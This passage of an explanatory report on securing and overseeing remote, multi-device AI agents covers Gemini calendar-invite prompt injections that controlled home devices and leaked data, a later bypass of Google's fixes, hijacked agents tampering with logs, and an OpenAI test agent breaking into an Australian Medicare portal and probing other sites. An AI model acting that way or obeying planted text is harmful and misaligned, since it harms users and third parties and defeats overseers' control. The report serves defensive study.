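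In this way, the researchers opened windows, turned on a boiler and switched on lights. On Android phones, they also made the assistant open other apps. They started a video call that showed the user, and sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside website. These apps had permissions that Gemini's own agents lacked, so the attack reached further than one would expect from a list of Gemini's tools.

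The paper lists 14 attack scenarios. One, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, comes from another researcher's earlier work. Another is a worm that would email itself to the user's contacts. The paper explains how it could work but describes no test.

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by how easy the attack is and how much harm it could do, using a method adapted from a car-security standard. They conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although in their own list it is 10 of 14, or 71%. They rated opening the windows as critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the residents at home. They rated the burglary risk one level lower, as severe. They do not report how often each attack worked, so their ratings cannot replace the invented 1% in the example above.

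The attacker needed only the victim's email address. A user could block some attacks by setting the calendar to accept invitations only from known senders, but this would not stop a hostile spouse, boss or colleague.

### Google's repairs and a second attack

In a response printed in the paper, Google says it now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, including device control and actions that cross between apps. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that looks for planted instructions. Google tested these fixes by repeating the original attacks with many variations. The confirmations matter most for limiting spread between devices, because they apply even when the classifier misses the planted text.

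Google had already listed two of these types of defence, classifiers and user confirmation, among five layers of protection in June 2025. Nassi and colleagues say the layers were missing or ineffective during their tests.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that one of the same researchers then got past the repairs and controlled home devices again. It also warns that Gemini's account-wide memory could carry an attack from a phone to the user's other devices. The researcher reported the new attack to Google in August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement about its repairs. Google confirmed in November that an improved classifier blocked it.

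In the original paper, Nassi and colleagues estimated that an attacker facing a good combination of defences would need months of preparation, expert knowledge and a cluster of specialised processors. Google did not use the exact combination they proposed, but the second attack seems to have needed far less than that, so the estimate looks optimistic.

Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (April 2026) that a company cannot "solve" prompt injection and move on. Google now generates variations of each new attack to retrain its classifiers, and restricts which tools the assistant may use one after another. It measures attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish gives no success rates. The public evidence therefore shows that Google closed the reported routes, but not how likely a new attack is to succeed.

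### Errors without an attacker

An agent can also cause damage across devices by mistake. The simplest mistake is sending a command to the wrong device, such as restarting the server customers are using instead of the test server. The direct damage usually stays on that one machine.

One wrong belief can cause errors on several devices. Suppose an agent reads the phone's location from an hour ago and concludes that the user has left home. It might lock the doors, turn off the heating and shut down a laptop that is still running a long job. Each command would be reasonable if the user were out, so a check that examines one command at a time could approve all of them.

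Two agents can also issue conflicting orders. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that they are working from home, and one agent adjusts the lights to suit. A scheduled evening routine then tries to dim them to 20%. Both orders come from legitimate sources, so checking who sent them does not determine which should take priority.

### HearthNet's fresh commands and leases

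HearthNet is an experimental smart-home system that addresses outdated state and conflicting commands. Its four agents each run on a separate machine in the home. A root agent receives the user's requests and divides up the work. One manager agent handles lights, speakers and similar devices, and another operates apps on an Android phone. The fourth agent, the librarian, cannot control anything, but records commands, decisions and results in a Git repository, which keeps every earlier version of its contents and gives each one an identifier.

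These identifiers let HearthNet check whether a command is fresh. For the lights, the process works as follows.

1. The manager loads the latest version of the shared record and proposes a change, such as setting the lights to 50%. It includes the identifier of the version it used.
2. The root agent compares that identifier with the latest one. If the relevant state has changed since, it rejects the command, and the manager has to read the new state and ask again.
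3. The root agent checks the proposal against the user's current wishes and a stored policy, which lists the types of device and action allowed to each manager.
4. If the proposal passes, the root agent issues a lease, a permission to act that expires at a set time.
5. The manager sends the command with its lease to an adapter, a simple program that operates the lights. The adapter rejects the command if the lease is missing, expired, out of date or for something else.

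A lease specifies the manager, the device, the permitted action and its range of values. In this example, it might let one manager set the lights to any brightness below 60% for the next minute. The manager could not use that lease to set the lights to 100% or to open a door. The lease also records why the root agent granted it, so a person can review the decision later.

Zhan and colleagues tested HearthNet with about ten real devices, including Philips lights, speakers, a camera and a television. They ran each test five times.

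| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Carry out a vague request across several devices | 4 of 5 |
| Detect and resolve a conflict | 5 of 5 |
| Reject a command based on old state | 5 of 5 |
| Reject an expired or invalid lease | 5 of 5 |
| Valid commands wrongly rejected | 0 |

In the old-state test, a restarted manager tried to repeat a command from before the restart. HearthNet rejected it because the home's state had since changed. Checking a lease almost always took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, while a typical request took eight seconds because of the calls to the models.

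With only five trials, a check that fails one time in ten would still pass all of them about 59% of the time. The small number of trials matters less for the lease check, in which an ordinary program compares a few stored values, than for resolving conflicts, which depends on a model's judgment.

In the one failed request, the phone manager mistook one app's icon for another and tapped the wrong one. The manager had valid permission, so the lease could not catch the mistake. HearthNet recorded the error so that someone could diagnose it afterwards.

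Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but are otherwise honest, and they don't test hijacked agents or deliberately repeated messages. This is a serious gap because the root agent reads the user's requests and issues every lease. If an attacker hijacked it with planted text, it could issue a valid lease for the attacker's command. The design would be stronger if an ordinary program issued the leases under rules that the agents could not change. The tests also don't show how HearthNet would perform with more devices, where frequent changes might make many commands out of date before they arrived.

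### ADF-EA's device contracts

A fresh, authorised command can still be wrong for the device. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that checks each command against a contract for the device, a description that software can check. The contract covers when the agent may use a function, what effect the function should have, what evidence would confirm the effect, and what to do if something goes wrong.

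In one example, a heater accepts target temperatures from 20°C to 100°C. After a command to heat something to 80°C, the contract requires proof from a separate sensor instead of the heater's own reply. The sensor must give three readings in a row between 79°C and 81°C, all taken within the last 20 seconds.

Before sending a command, ADF-EA checks that the device is available, that the command's values are allowed and that earlier steps took effect. It also keeps a record of unfinished work when the agent changes its plan. For example, if a household robot has to put an object in a cabinet and the agent asks to open the cabinet a second time, the right response depends on what happened after the first command.

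| What ADF-EA knows | Response |
|---|---|
| A reliable reading shows that the cabinet never opened | Try again, if the contract allows it |
| The cabinet opened but has since closed | Open it again, because the next step needs it open |
| There is no reliable reading | Look again or stop |
| The cabinet is still open | Reject the command as unnecessary |

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with three alternatives: sending commands directly, and their own versions of two earlier methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls. They used 17 situations, including missing sensor readings, readings from the wrong object and a change of plan after an uncertain result. The agent could properly finish the task in 14 of them. They tested each method once in each situation, for a total of 68 runs.

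| | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished with proper evidence, of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Commands that broke a rule | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats among them | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

None of the methods blocked a legitimate command. But the 17 situations were variations on three tasks in a simple simulator, with scripted requests and no language model. ADF-EA's developers chose the situations and scored the methods by the kind of rules that ADF-EA enforces. The result is good evidence that the program works as designed, but weaker evidence that it would beat the other methods in a real home.

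A second test used language models in a simulated room with a light, a door and a lock. Two models each completed all nine feasible tasks with and without ADF-EA. Each model wrongly declared success in 6 of 18 runs without ADF-EA and in no valid run with it. The checks raised one model's calls from 89 to 118 because the agent kept proposing commands that ADF-EA rejected. In another 150 runs with five common agent frameworks, ADF-EA blocked all 50 commands that direct control had sent to unavailable devices and still allowed all 50 permitted completions.

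Contracts can also stop useful work. In three simulated household runs, the robot put the object in the cabinet, but evidence of this never arrived. ADF-EA refused to repeat the action, and the agents gave up, leaving the cabinet open. Refusing is right if a repeat could cause damage, but it only wastes the user's time if the action is harmless. In a separate test of six new combinations of actions, ADF-EA misread one task and stopped at the start, while the simpler methods completed all six.

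All these tests used simulated devices. ADF-EA also relies on its contracts being correct and on every command passing through it. If a contract wrongly lists a lock's state reports as reliable, ADF-EA will accept a false report. Li and colleagues have not tested real sensors or several agents sharing the same limits at once, and the tests they describe in detail involve faults, not attackers.

### What a permitted command can still do

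Neither HearthNet nor ADF-EA checks where the idea for a command came from, so a command that serves an attacker can pass every check in both systems. If a planted invitation leads an agent to open a window, HearthNet's record may be up to date and its policy may allow the home manager to open windows. ADF-EA's contract may confirm that the window is closed and the motor works, and its sensor may then confirm that the window opened as commanded.

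To address this problem, Nassi and colleagues recommend that once an assistant has read content from outside, it should ask the user before starting another agent or app. An ordinary program can easily enforce this rule. But an assistant that reads email and calendars all day would have to ask very often, and users may stop reading the questions.

The Frontier Model Forum describes another approach, called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a restricted program and tracks where the program's data came from. Fixed rules can then block actions that would use untrusted data in a forbidden way. For example, a meeting title could appear in the user's schedule but could not create a command to open the window. This approach is less effective against false information. If the user has asked for the heating to come on before each meeting at home, a false meeting could still turn it on.

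### Separate agents or temporary permissions

Using a separate agent for each device limits damage well, but it rules out many of the tasks that make a shared agent useful. In the earlier DevicesWorld example, an agent had to combine details from two phones on a Linux machine. With separate agents, the user would have to transfer the information between devices.

The agents could pass information to each other directly, but a planted instruction could travel with it. A safer compromise is to let them exchange only fixed types of data. A calendar agent might send the home agent the time of the next meeting, but not its title. The time cannot contain an instruction, although it can be false. Someone has to define each exchange in advance, so this approach suits routine tasks better than unexpected requests.

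The alternative is one agent with narrow, temporary permissions. For a task that needs only the phone and the laptop, the agent would receive access to those two devices and lose it when the task ended. In the five-device example, the expected loss is then 0.098V, which is 60% lower than with full access but almost double that with separate agents. The Frontier Model Forum calls this approach promising but still an open research question. It points out that such permissions are awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox. The user must either grant access again each time or leave it in place.

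Before the agent reads any outside text, the user or a fixed program should decide which permissions each task needs. If the shared model decides, an attacker who hijacks it can use it to request more.

Planted text can stay in the agent's context after a permission ends. In the Gemini attacks, the instruction did not take effect until the user's next message. If the agent reads a hostile invitation during a calendar task and later receives access to the door for another task, the instruction may still be in its context. Temporary permissions work best if the harness starts each task with a fresh context and keeps outside text out of long-term memory. The drawback is that the agent forgets things the user may expect it to remember.

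Most households and small teams can use different arrangements for different devices, because their devices differ in value. Suppose that the front-door lock in the five-device example is worth 10V and the other four devices are worth V each. A shared agent with full access has an expected loss of about 0.69V. If the owner gives the lock its own agent, the total expected loss falls to about 0.26V, and the shared agent can still use the other four devices together. The shared agent can no longer unlock the door automatically as part of a larger task, but that is a small drawback compared with removing more than 60% of the expected loss.

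## How can people see and approve what a remote agent does?

People can watch a remote agent's screen, read its session log or check the records of the systems it used. Each source is incomplete, so an investigator usually needs more than one. Requiring approval for every action can prevent harm that a review of the finished work would catch too late, but the agent may sit idle for hours waiting for an answer. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Records also help only if someone examines them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not discover the break-in until August.

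### Three views of one run

While a Cloud Agent repairs the failing test, Cursor streams its progress to the user. If the agent needs to click through an application, the harness gives that work to a separate agent, which also records the screen, according to Ma. A live view helps the user catch visible mistakes, such as an agent filling in the wrong form. It doesn't show what a command does in the background. It also works only while someone is watching, and a person running ten agents can't watch them all.

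The session log covers the whole run, including the hours when nobody was watching. It contains the tool calls and the text they returned, but not everything that happened while the tools ran. Suppose a script hidden in a downloaded library sends the project's code to an attacker whenever the tests run. The log would contain the test command and the message that the tests passed, but no sign of the theft unless the script printed something.

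The systems the agent contacts keep their own records. A mail service stores sent messages, a code host lists uploads, and a firewall may record the connection that the hidden script made. The agent usually can't alter these records, so they are a good check on the session log. But a web server's record of a request doesn't show why the agent made it, or even that it came from an agent.

| View | Best for | What it can miss |
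|---|---|---|
| Live screen | Noticing a visible mistake in time to intervene | Background activity, and anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Session log | Reconstructing the agent's steps and instructions | What a program did without printing it |
| Affected system's records | Confirming what reached that system | The agent's instructions, and its actions elsewhere |

### A log the agent can edit

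When the harness runs inside the sandbox, it often writes its log to a file there. A hijacked agent could send out the code and then delete the log lines that recorded it, and any other program with permission to change the file could tamper with it too. Rivet therefore recommends writing audit logs from outside the sandbox. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also destroy the log, for instance by filling the disk or crashing the machine, and a sandbox that has crashed can't report the failure.

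Some logs add a fingerprint to each entry, computed from that entry and the one before, so that if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This is little help if the agent can rewrite the whole file, because it can also recompute the fingerprints. To detect that, someone has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agent can't reach it.

A harness running outside the sandbox can record each tool call before sending it in, so the agent can't remove the entry later. But the harness still depends on the sandbox for the result. If the agent replaces the test program with one that always prints "all tests passed", the log will record that output whether or not the code works. To verify the agent's fix, someone has to run the original tests on a clean machine.

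Even a log that no agent can edit may have gaps. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had stopped it from publishing some audit-log events, including changes to API keys, users and service accounts. Someone could therefore have changed a key during that period without the log showing it. OpenAI fixed the fault and added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also storing the name of whoever made a change with the changed item, as a second source if the log fails again.

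### Approving actions or reviewing results

Cursor lets its Cloud Agents run commands without asking for permission because a remote agent could wait hours for an answer that a user at the keyboard can give in seconds.

Waiting for approvals can add hours to a run. Suppose it needs 40. A user at the keyboard who took ten seconds for each would spend less than seven minutes in total. If the user were out and took an average of six minutes to answer on a phone, the agent would wait for four hours. If the agent first asked after the user had gone to bed, it might do nothing until morning.

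Approving each action also protects less than it seems to. A user who approves the command to run the tests has approved running all the code in the test files, which few people will read first. After 39 harmless requests, the user may not read the fortieth carefully either.

Reviewing the result takes much less attention, because a Cloud Agent submits its work as a draft pull request and a person can examine one set of changes instead of 40 commands. Cursor also recommends having its automated reviewers check the code before release. Reviewing the result works well for faults in the code itself, because the change can't be merged into the main branch until a person has reviewed it.

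A pull request shows the files an agent changed, but not the commands it ran or the network connections it made while changing them. The agent may already have caused harm beyond those changes by the time a reviewer opens the pull request.

| Harm | Can approval of each action prevent it? | Can review of the pull request prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code joins the main branch | Yes | Yes |
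| The agent sends private code to an attacker | Yes, if the request makes this clear | No |
| The agent deletes customer records | Yes, if the request makes this clear | No |
| The agent emails a customer | Yes | No |
| The agent uploads a password to a public repository | Yes, if the user checks the files | No, because the uploaded branch is already public |
| An automated build runs harmful code with company secrets | Yes, if the user checks the code before upload | Often not, because many builds start on upload |

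It is better to let an unattended agent work freely where mistakes do little harm and require approval elsewhere. In a disposable virtual machine with a closed network, the agent can edit files and run tests without asking, since the worst likely result is a ruined copy. To email a customer or delete a record, it would have to use a separate tool outside the sandbox. That tool would hold the request until a person answered, and reject it if nobody answered within a set time. The agent could do other work while it waited.

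An approval tool only works if the agent has no other way to take the same actions. If the agent's shell has open internet access and a password for the customer database, the agent can bypass the tool. A harness can't reliably prevent this by scanning for dangerous commands, because a command such as `python cleanup.py` doesn't show what the script deletes.

### Whose name is on the action

Records of an agent's actions are easier to interpret when the agent has its own identity. Cloud Agents, for example, access code through Cursor's app rather than with a person's credentials.

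Cursor also signs every commit (a saved set of code changes) that a Cloud Agent makes. The private key is in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. The code host checks the signature against the matching public key and displays a "Verified" badge. If someone alters the commit afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A hijacked agent shouldn't be able to steal the key, but Cursor would still sign the commits that agent makes.

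TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* describes Windows 365 for Agents, which lets a company give an agent a separate identity and its own Cloud PC, a Windows computer that Microsoft hosts. The agent can use older programs that have no API through their on-screen interface, as an employee would. Administrators manage these machines with Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, and Entra, its identity service, and can give the agent's identity fewer permissions than a human employee has.

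Suppose an agent deletes 300 customer files at 2:14 a.m., and the company's file service records the deletion. The account the agent used determines what an investigator can learn from that record.

| Question | Agent has its own account | Agent borrows the user's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent or the user delete the files? | Probably the agent, unless someone else used its account | The record has the user's name in either case |
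| Which run was responsible? | Clear only if each run has its own account or identifier | The investigator has to match times with the session log |
| What else could the agent have reached? | Whatever its own account allows | Everything the user's account allows |
| Did the user ask for this, or did planted text cause it? | The investigator needs the session log | The investigator needs the session log |

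If the agent had borrowed the user's account, the investigator would look in the session log for a deletion command at about 2:14. Finding one would point strongly to the agent. If there were none, the user, a thief or a script the agent had started earlier could be responsible. An agent that works in the user's signed-in browser creates the same uncertainty on every website it visits.

Separate accounts take work, because someone has to create them, limit their permissions and remove them when the agent is no longer in use. That work is usually worthwhile for an agent that can delete or send things. If 50 agents shared one account, their actions would be separate from the user's but not from each other's.

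### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of a public product. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

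OpenAI later explained to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through its public reporting page without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

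Documents released in the Australian parliament on November 23 give a detailed timeline.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. (June 18 in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
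| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI did not know about the break-in for most of the 88 days before the portal went offline. It found the break-in through a review of old test and training runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had had the evidence since June, but nobody had looked for it. Checking the agent's answer probably would not have revealed the break-in either, because a correct figure for medical spending looks the same however the agent obtained it.

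OpenAI then took about another 29 days to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Ongoing checks justify calling a finding provisional, but they are a weak reason to leave a government unaware that its server had a flaw anyone could use. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at a parliamentary hearing on October 6, saying it was better to notify people with partial information. OpenAI had also sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours.

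Services Australia had its own records but had not noticed the break-in. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Once the agency knew what to look for, its security team checked the records for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had left out.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia published 18 recommendations from its rapid review on November 10, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings, so the public still has no official explanation for the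 failure.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. One quick notice is encouraging, but it can't show how many incidents the alarm misses.

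Searching old records is slow and expensive by comparison. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company has about 50 petabytes of data to examine and says the work costs more than US$500,000 a day. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Both companies are searching their own records, so outsiders must rely largely on what they report.

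### Who holds the records

After an incident, the evidence is usually split between several parties. For a cloud agent, the division is roughly as follows.

| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The session log and records from its own servers | Records from inside the affected system |
| Employer | Sign-ins, changes to settings and the history of its code | A complete record of each run, unless it exports one |
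| User | The conversation, the result and any screen recording | The provider's internal records |
| Affected third party | Requests that reached its systems | The agent's instructions, and often the fact that it was an agent |

Cursor lets team administrators review runs in a dashboard, and Enterprise teams can send audit logs to their own storage or security-monitoring system. These logs cover sign-ins and administrative changes, such as a new network policy, but not each command an agent runs. For more detail, a company can retrieve transcripts, run events and setup logs with Cursor's diagnostic tool. It can also add hooks, small programs that run at set points in an agent's work and can record what happens.

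A company that may need this evidence should copy it regularly to storage that neither the agent nor its user can change. Users can delete Cursor's transcripts on demand, so waiting until after an incident is risky. The copies will contain private code and perhaps passwords, so they need protection too.

The affected third party is in the weakest position to see what an agent did. Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI could connect the visit to a particular agent and task.

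### What the law requires

Australia had no rule requiring OpenAI to report what its agent had done. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to give notice, and said they would welcome a legal requirement. Albanese has promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with legislation planned for 2027.

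The published recommendations are more cautious. They are for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

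A reporting deadline would have helped only partly in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 48 hours of discovering the incident, the email could have arrived about 27 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to keep the automatically generated logs of any system the Act classes as high-risk. They must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk systems would normally include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that repairs a failing test.

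This duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If an employer runs the harness on its own server, it controls the session log and has to keep it. If the log exists only on another company's servers and the employer can't export it or set how long it lasts, the duty may require little of the employer. Article 19 places a similar duty on the system's provider, again only for logs under its control. But the Act's "provider" is the company that puts the AI system on the market, which may not be the company that hosts the harness.

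These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 26 does not give third parties harmed by an agent the right to see the deployer's logs. An employer that rents a high-risk agent should agree in its contract on access to the session log, including how quickly the provider must hand it over after an incident.

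## How do you stop an agent that runs on other machines?

Closing the app or shutting the laptop may not stop a remote agent, because its loop can run on a server while its programs, subagents and scheduled commands run on other machines. To stop the agent reliably, the system has to save the cancellation in the run's stored record so that no server restarts the work. Someone then has to revoke the agent's credentials and check each device, and none of this undoes what the agent has already done. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long it takes to stop every part of a hosted run.

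### Why closing the app is not enough

The app for a remote agent only displays a run that happens elsewhere. If the user closes the app while a Cloud Agent is repairing the failing test, Cursor's servers keep querying the model and sending commands to the virtual machine. With My Machines, closing the laptop stops the commands that run on it, but the loop in Cursor's cloud can still use web-based tools. Even with a local harness, closing the laptop may only pause the agent until the laptop wakes.

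A full stop has to deal with five things.

| What may continue | Why | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | It runs on a server | A stored cancellation that the harness checks before each step |
| Processes in the sandbox | A command can start a program that keeps running after the command ends | Ending every process, or suspending the machine |
| Subagents | Each has its own loop, perhaps on another machine | Cancelling every agent that belongs to the task |
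| Credentials | A copied token works until it expires or someone revokes it | Revoking it at the service that issued it |
| Scheduled actions | The device stores them and needs no further contact with the harness | Deleting them on the device, or a lease that the device checks |

Stopping the harness is more reliable than telling the model to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures how many more commands an agent runs after receiving a halt notice. The agent is checking a server's health, and the notice arrives after its first or second command, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. A stop button should make the harness refuse further tool calls, because the agent can then run no more commands, whatever the model does.

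### A stop that survives a restart

Durable execution can restart an agent that an administrator meant to stop. If the administrator kills the server running the agent's loop, both Temporal and Anthropic's Managed Agents treat this as a crash and resume the run. Killing the sandbox may not help either, because the model can request a new one.

The cancellation therefore has to go into the same stored state that the recovery system reads.

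1. The user presses stop, and the service adds a cancellation to the run's record.
2. The service confirms the stop to the user only after saving that entry.
3. Any server that loads the run finds the cancellation and starts no new model call or tool call.
4. The harness sends the cancellation to steps already in progress and ends the processes they started.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) says that each turn of an agent's work should have exactly one recorded reason for ending. Without one, a recovery system can't distinguish a run that the user stopped from one that crashed. Joshi also requires that no new tool calls or model requests start after a stop. Joshi's own harness passed its tests of that core requirement but failed the wider checklist item on stopping.

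In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small programs with no model involved. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, so an email could go out after the user had read that the agent had stopped. Three of the frameworks cancelled cleanly when the tool was written so that Python could interrupt it.

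Khan found the same problem in Temporal, which delivers a cancellation to a running step only through the step's heartbeats. A step that sent no heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation. An otherwise identical step with heartbeats received the cancellation in time and did not act. Developers therefore need heartbeats to make long steps stoppable, as well as to detect crashes.

Pausing an agent for approval can also fail to stop some actions. Five of the six frameworks can ask a person before an action, and in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, this happened to all 577 actions scheduled alongside the request and to none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. The parallel action may therefore already have happened by the time the user rejects the whole plan. Khan notes that models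 working on more natural tasks usually make changes one at a time, so the problem may seldom matter in everyday use. But someone can trigger it deliberately by planting an instruction.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. After a stop, it blocks further actions from that run, including those from leftover processes. It prevented every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Khan built both the tests and the remedy, so an outside test would be more convincing. SoundGate also can't stop an action that bypasses it.

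### Subagents that outlive their parent

Ma reports that a Cursor subagent can outlive the agent that started it and run on a different kind of machine. An agent that starts locally can also delegate work to the cloud. Suppose the agent repairing the test starts a subagent to update the project's documentation, and then finishes. A stop command sent to the first agent now has no effect, because that agent has already finished. Deleting its virtual machine won't stop the subagent either if the subagent runs on a different one.

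A stop command has to reach every agent that descends from the original request. One way is to give the whole task a single identifier and attach it to each subagent and tool call. The stop command marks that identifier as cancelled, and every harness checks it before starting a step or another subagent. This is safer than stopping subagents from a list, because one of them could start another that isn't on the list.

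Some systems also reassign work when an agent stops responding. In the smart-home system HearthNet, the root agent marks a manager as unresponsive after it misses two consecutive heartbeats. According to Zhan and colleagues, the root agent then reissues the unfinished task if another manager can do it, and otherwise queues it to retry later. A user who switched off the phone to stop its agent could therefore find another machine continuing the task, and would have to cancel it at the root agent.

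### One stop on three devices

In this invented example, an agent is running tests on a cloud virtual machine, sending progress messages from the user's phone, and warming the user's home through a heating controller. At 6:00 p.m. the agent receives a five-minute lease for the controller and sends three commands: turn on the heating now, raise the temperature to 21°C at 6:04, and raise it to 24°C at 6:10. At 6:01 the controller loses its internet connection but still has the schedule.

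| Time | Cloud virtual machine | Phone | Offline heating controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:02: the user presses stop | The loop starts no new steps; the tests and any programs they started run until the harness ends them | It receives no new commands; sent messages stay sent | The heating stays on, with two commands waiting |
| 6:03: the user revokes the agent's tokens | A leftover program can't use those tokens, but can still reach sites that need no login | The harness can't reconnect with its old token; the phone's own apps stay signed in | Nothing changes, and at 6:04 it raises the heating to 21°C |
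| 6:05: the lease expires | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | If it checks the lease, it refuses the 6:10 command; otherwise, it raises the heating to 24°C |

The stop and the revocation can't reach the controller while it is offline. The lease can still limit what the controller does, because the expiry time arrived with the commands, but only if the controller checks the lease before running each command. All three commands arrived at 6:00, when the lease was valid, so a check on arrival would have allowed all three. The controller also needs an accurate clock. If its clock were ten minutes slow, it would run the 6:04 command at 6:14, nine minutes after the lease expired.

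A one-minute lease would also have blocked the 6:04 command. But it would cut off a legitimate agent whenever an internet outage, even a harmless one, kept the agent from renewing the lease for a minute. Short leases are better suited to devices that can do damage quickly, such as door locks, than to thermostats.

Revoking tokens may not take effect immediately, even on machines that are online. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. A credential proxy like Anthropic's can help because it keeps the real credential out of the sandbox. If the proxy rejects the run's session token, a program left running loses access to every service it reaches through the proxy. Any token copied into the sandbox still needs revoking at the service that issued it.

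The heating also stays at 21°C after the lease expires until someone turns it down, because expiry ends the permission to give commands but doesn't reverse their effects. A controller could return to a preset temperature when a lease expires, but someone has to choose a safe one, since turning the heating off completely could freeze the pipes. The user can send a correction after a mistaken message and perhaps restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't retrieve private data that an attacker has copied.

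The best order for these steps depends on why the user is stopping the agent. If someone has hijacked it, the user should revoke its credentials immediately, even if that interrupts its work. If the agent has only misunderstood the task, letting it finish the current step may be safer, because a half-completed database change can be worse than either no change or a finished one. After a suspected attack, suspending the virtual machine is also better than deleting it, since its disk may hold the only record of what a leftover program did.

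### Who can stop what

Users can stop an agent on their own computer without the provider's help by disconnecting the computer from the network and quitting the device client. They need to do both, because a program already running on the computer may continue after it disconnects. If the agent's loop runs remotely, the harness may send its next command when the computer reconnects, unless the user cancels the run first.

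A provider can stop far more agents at once by withdrawing the model they depend on. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including users the order didn't cover. Global access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Withdrawing a model also halts local agents that depend on it, because their harnesses can't take another step without it. Programs those agents have already started can continue.

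The affected service can also act alone. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from.

| Who | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| User, through the app | Their own run, as far as the stop control reaches | Leftover processes, separate subagents and stored schedules |
| User, at the machine | Everything on that machine, by switching it off | A remote loop and work on other machines |
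| Harness provider | Every run it hosts | Commands already delivered to devices |
| Model provider | Every agent that needs its model | Programs already running, and agents using other models |
| Affected service | Access to its own systems | The agent's work everywhere else |

### How OpenAI's September pause ended

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and internal tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also expected to have to pause again. The September pause was its second halt in three months. On July 20, it had shut down the container service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI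 just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

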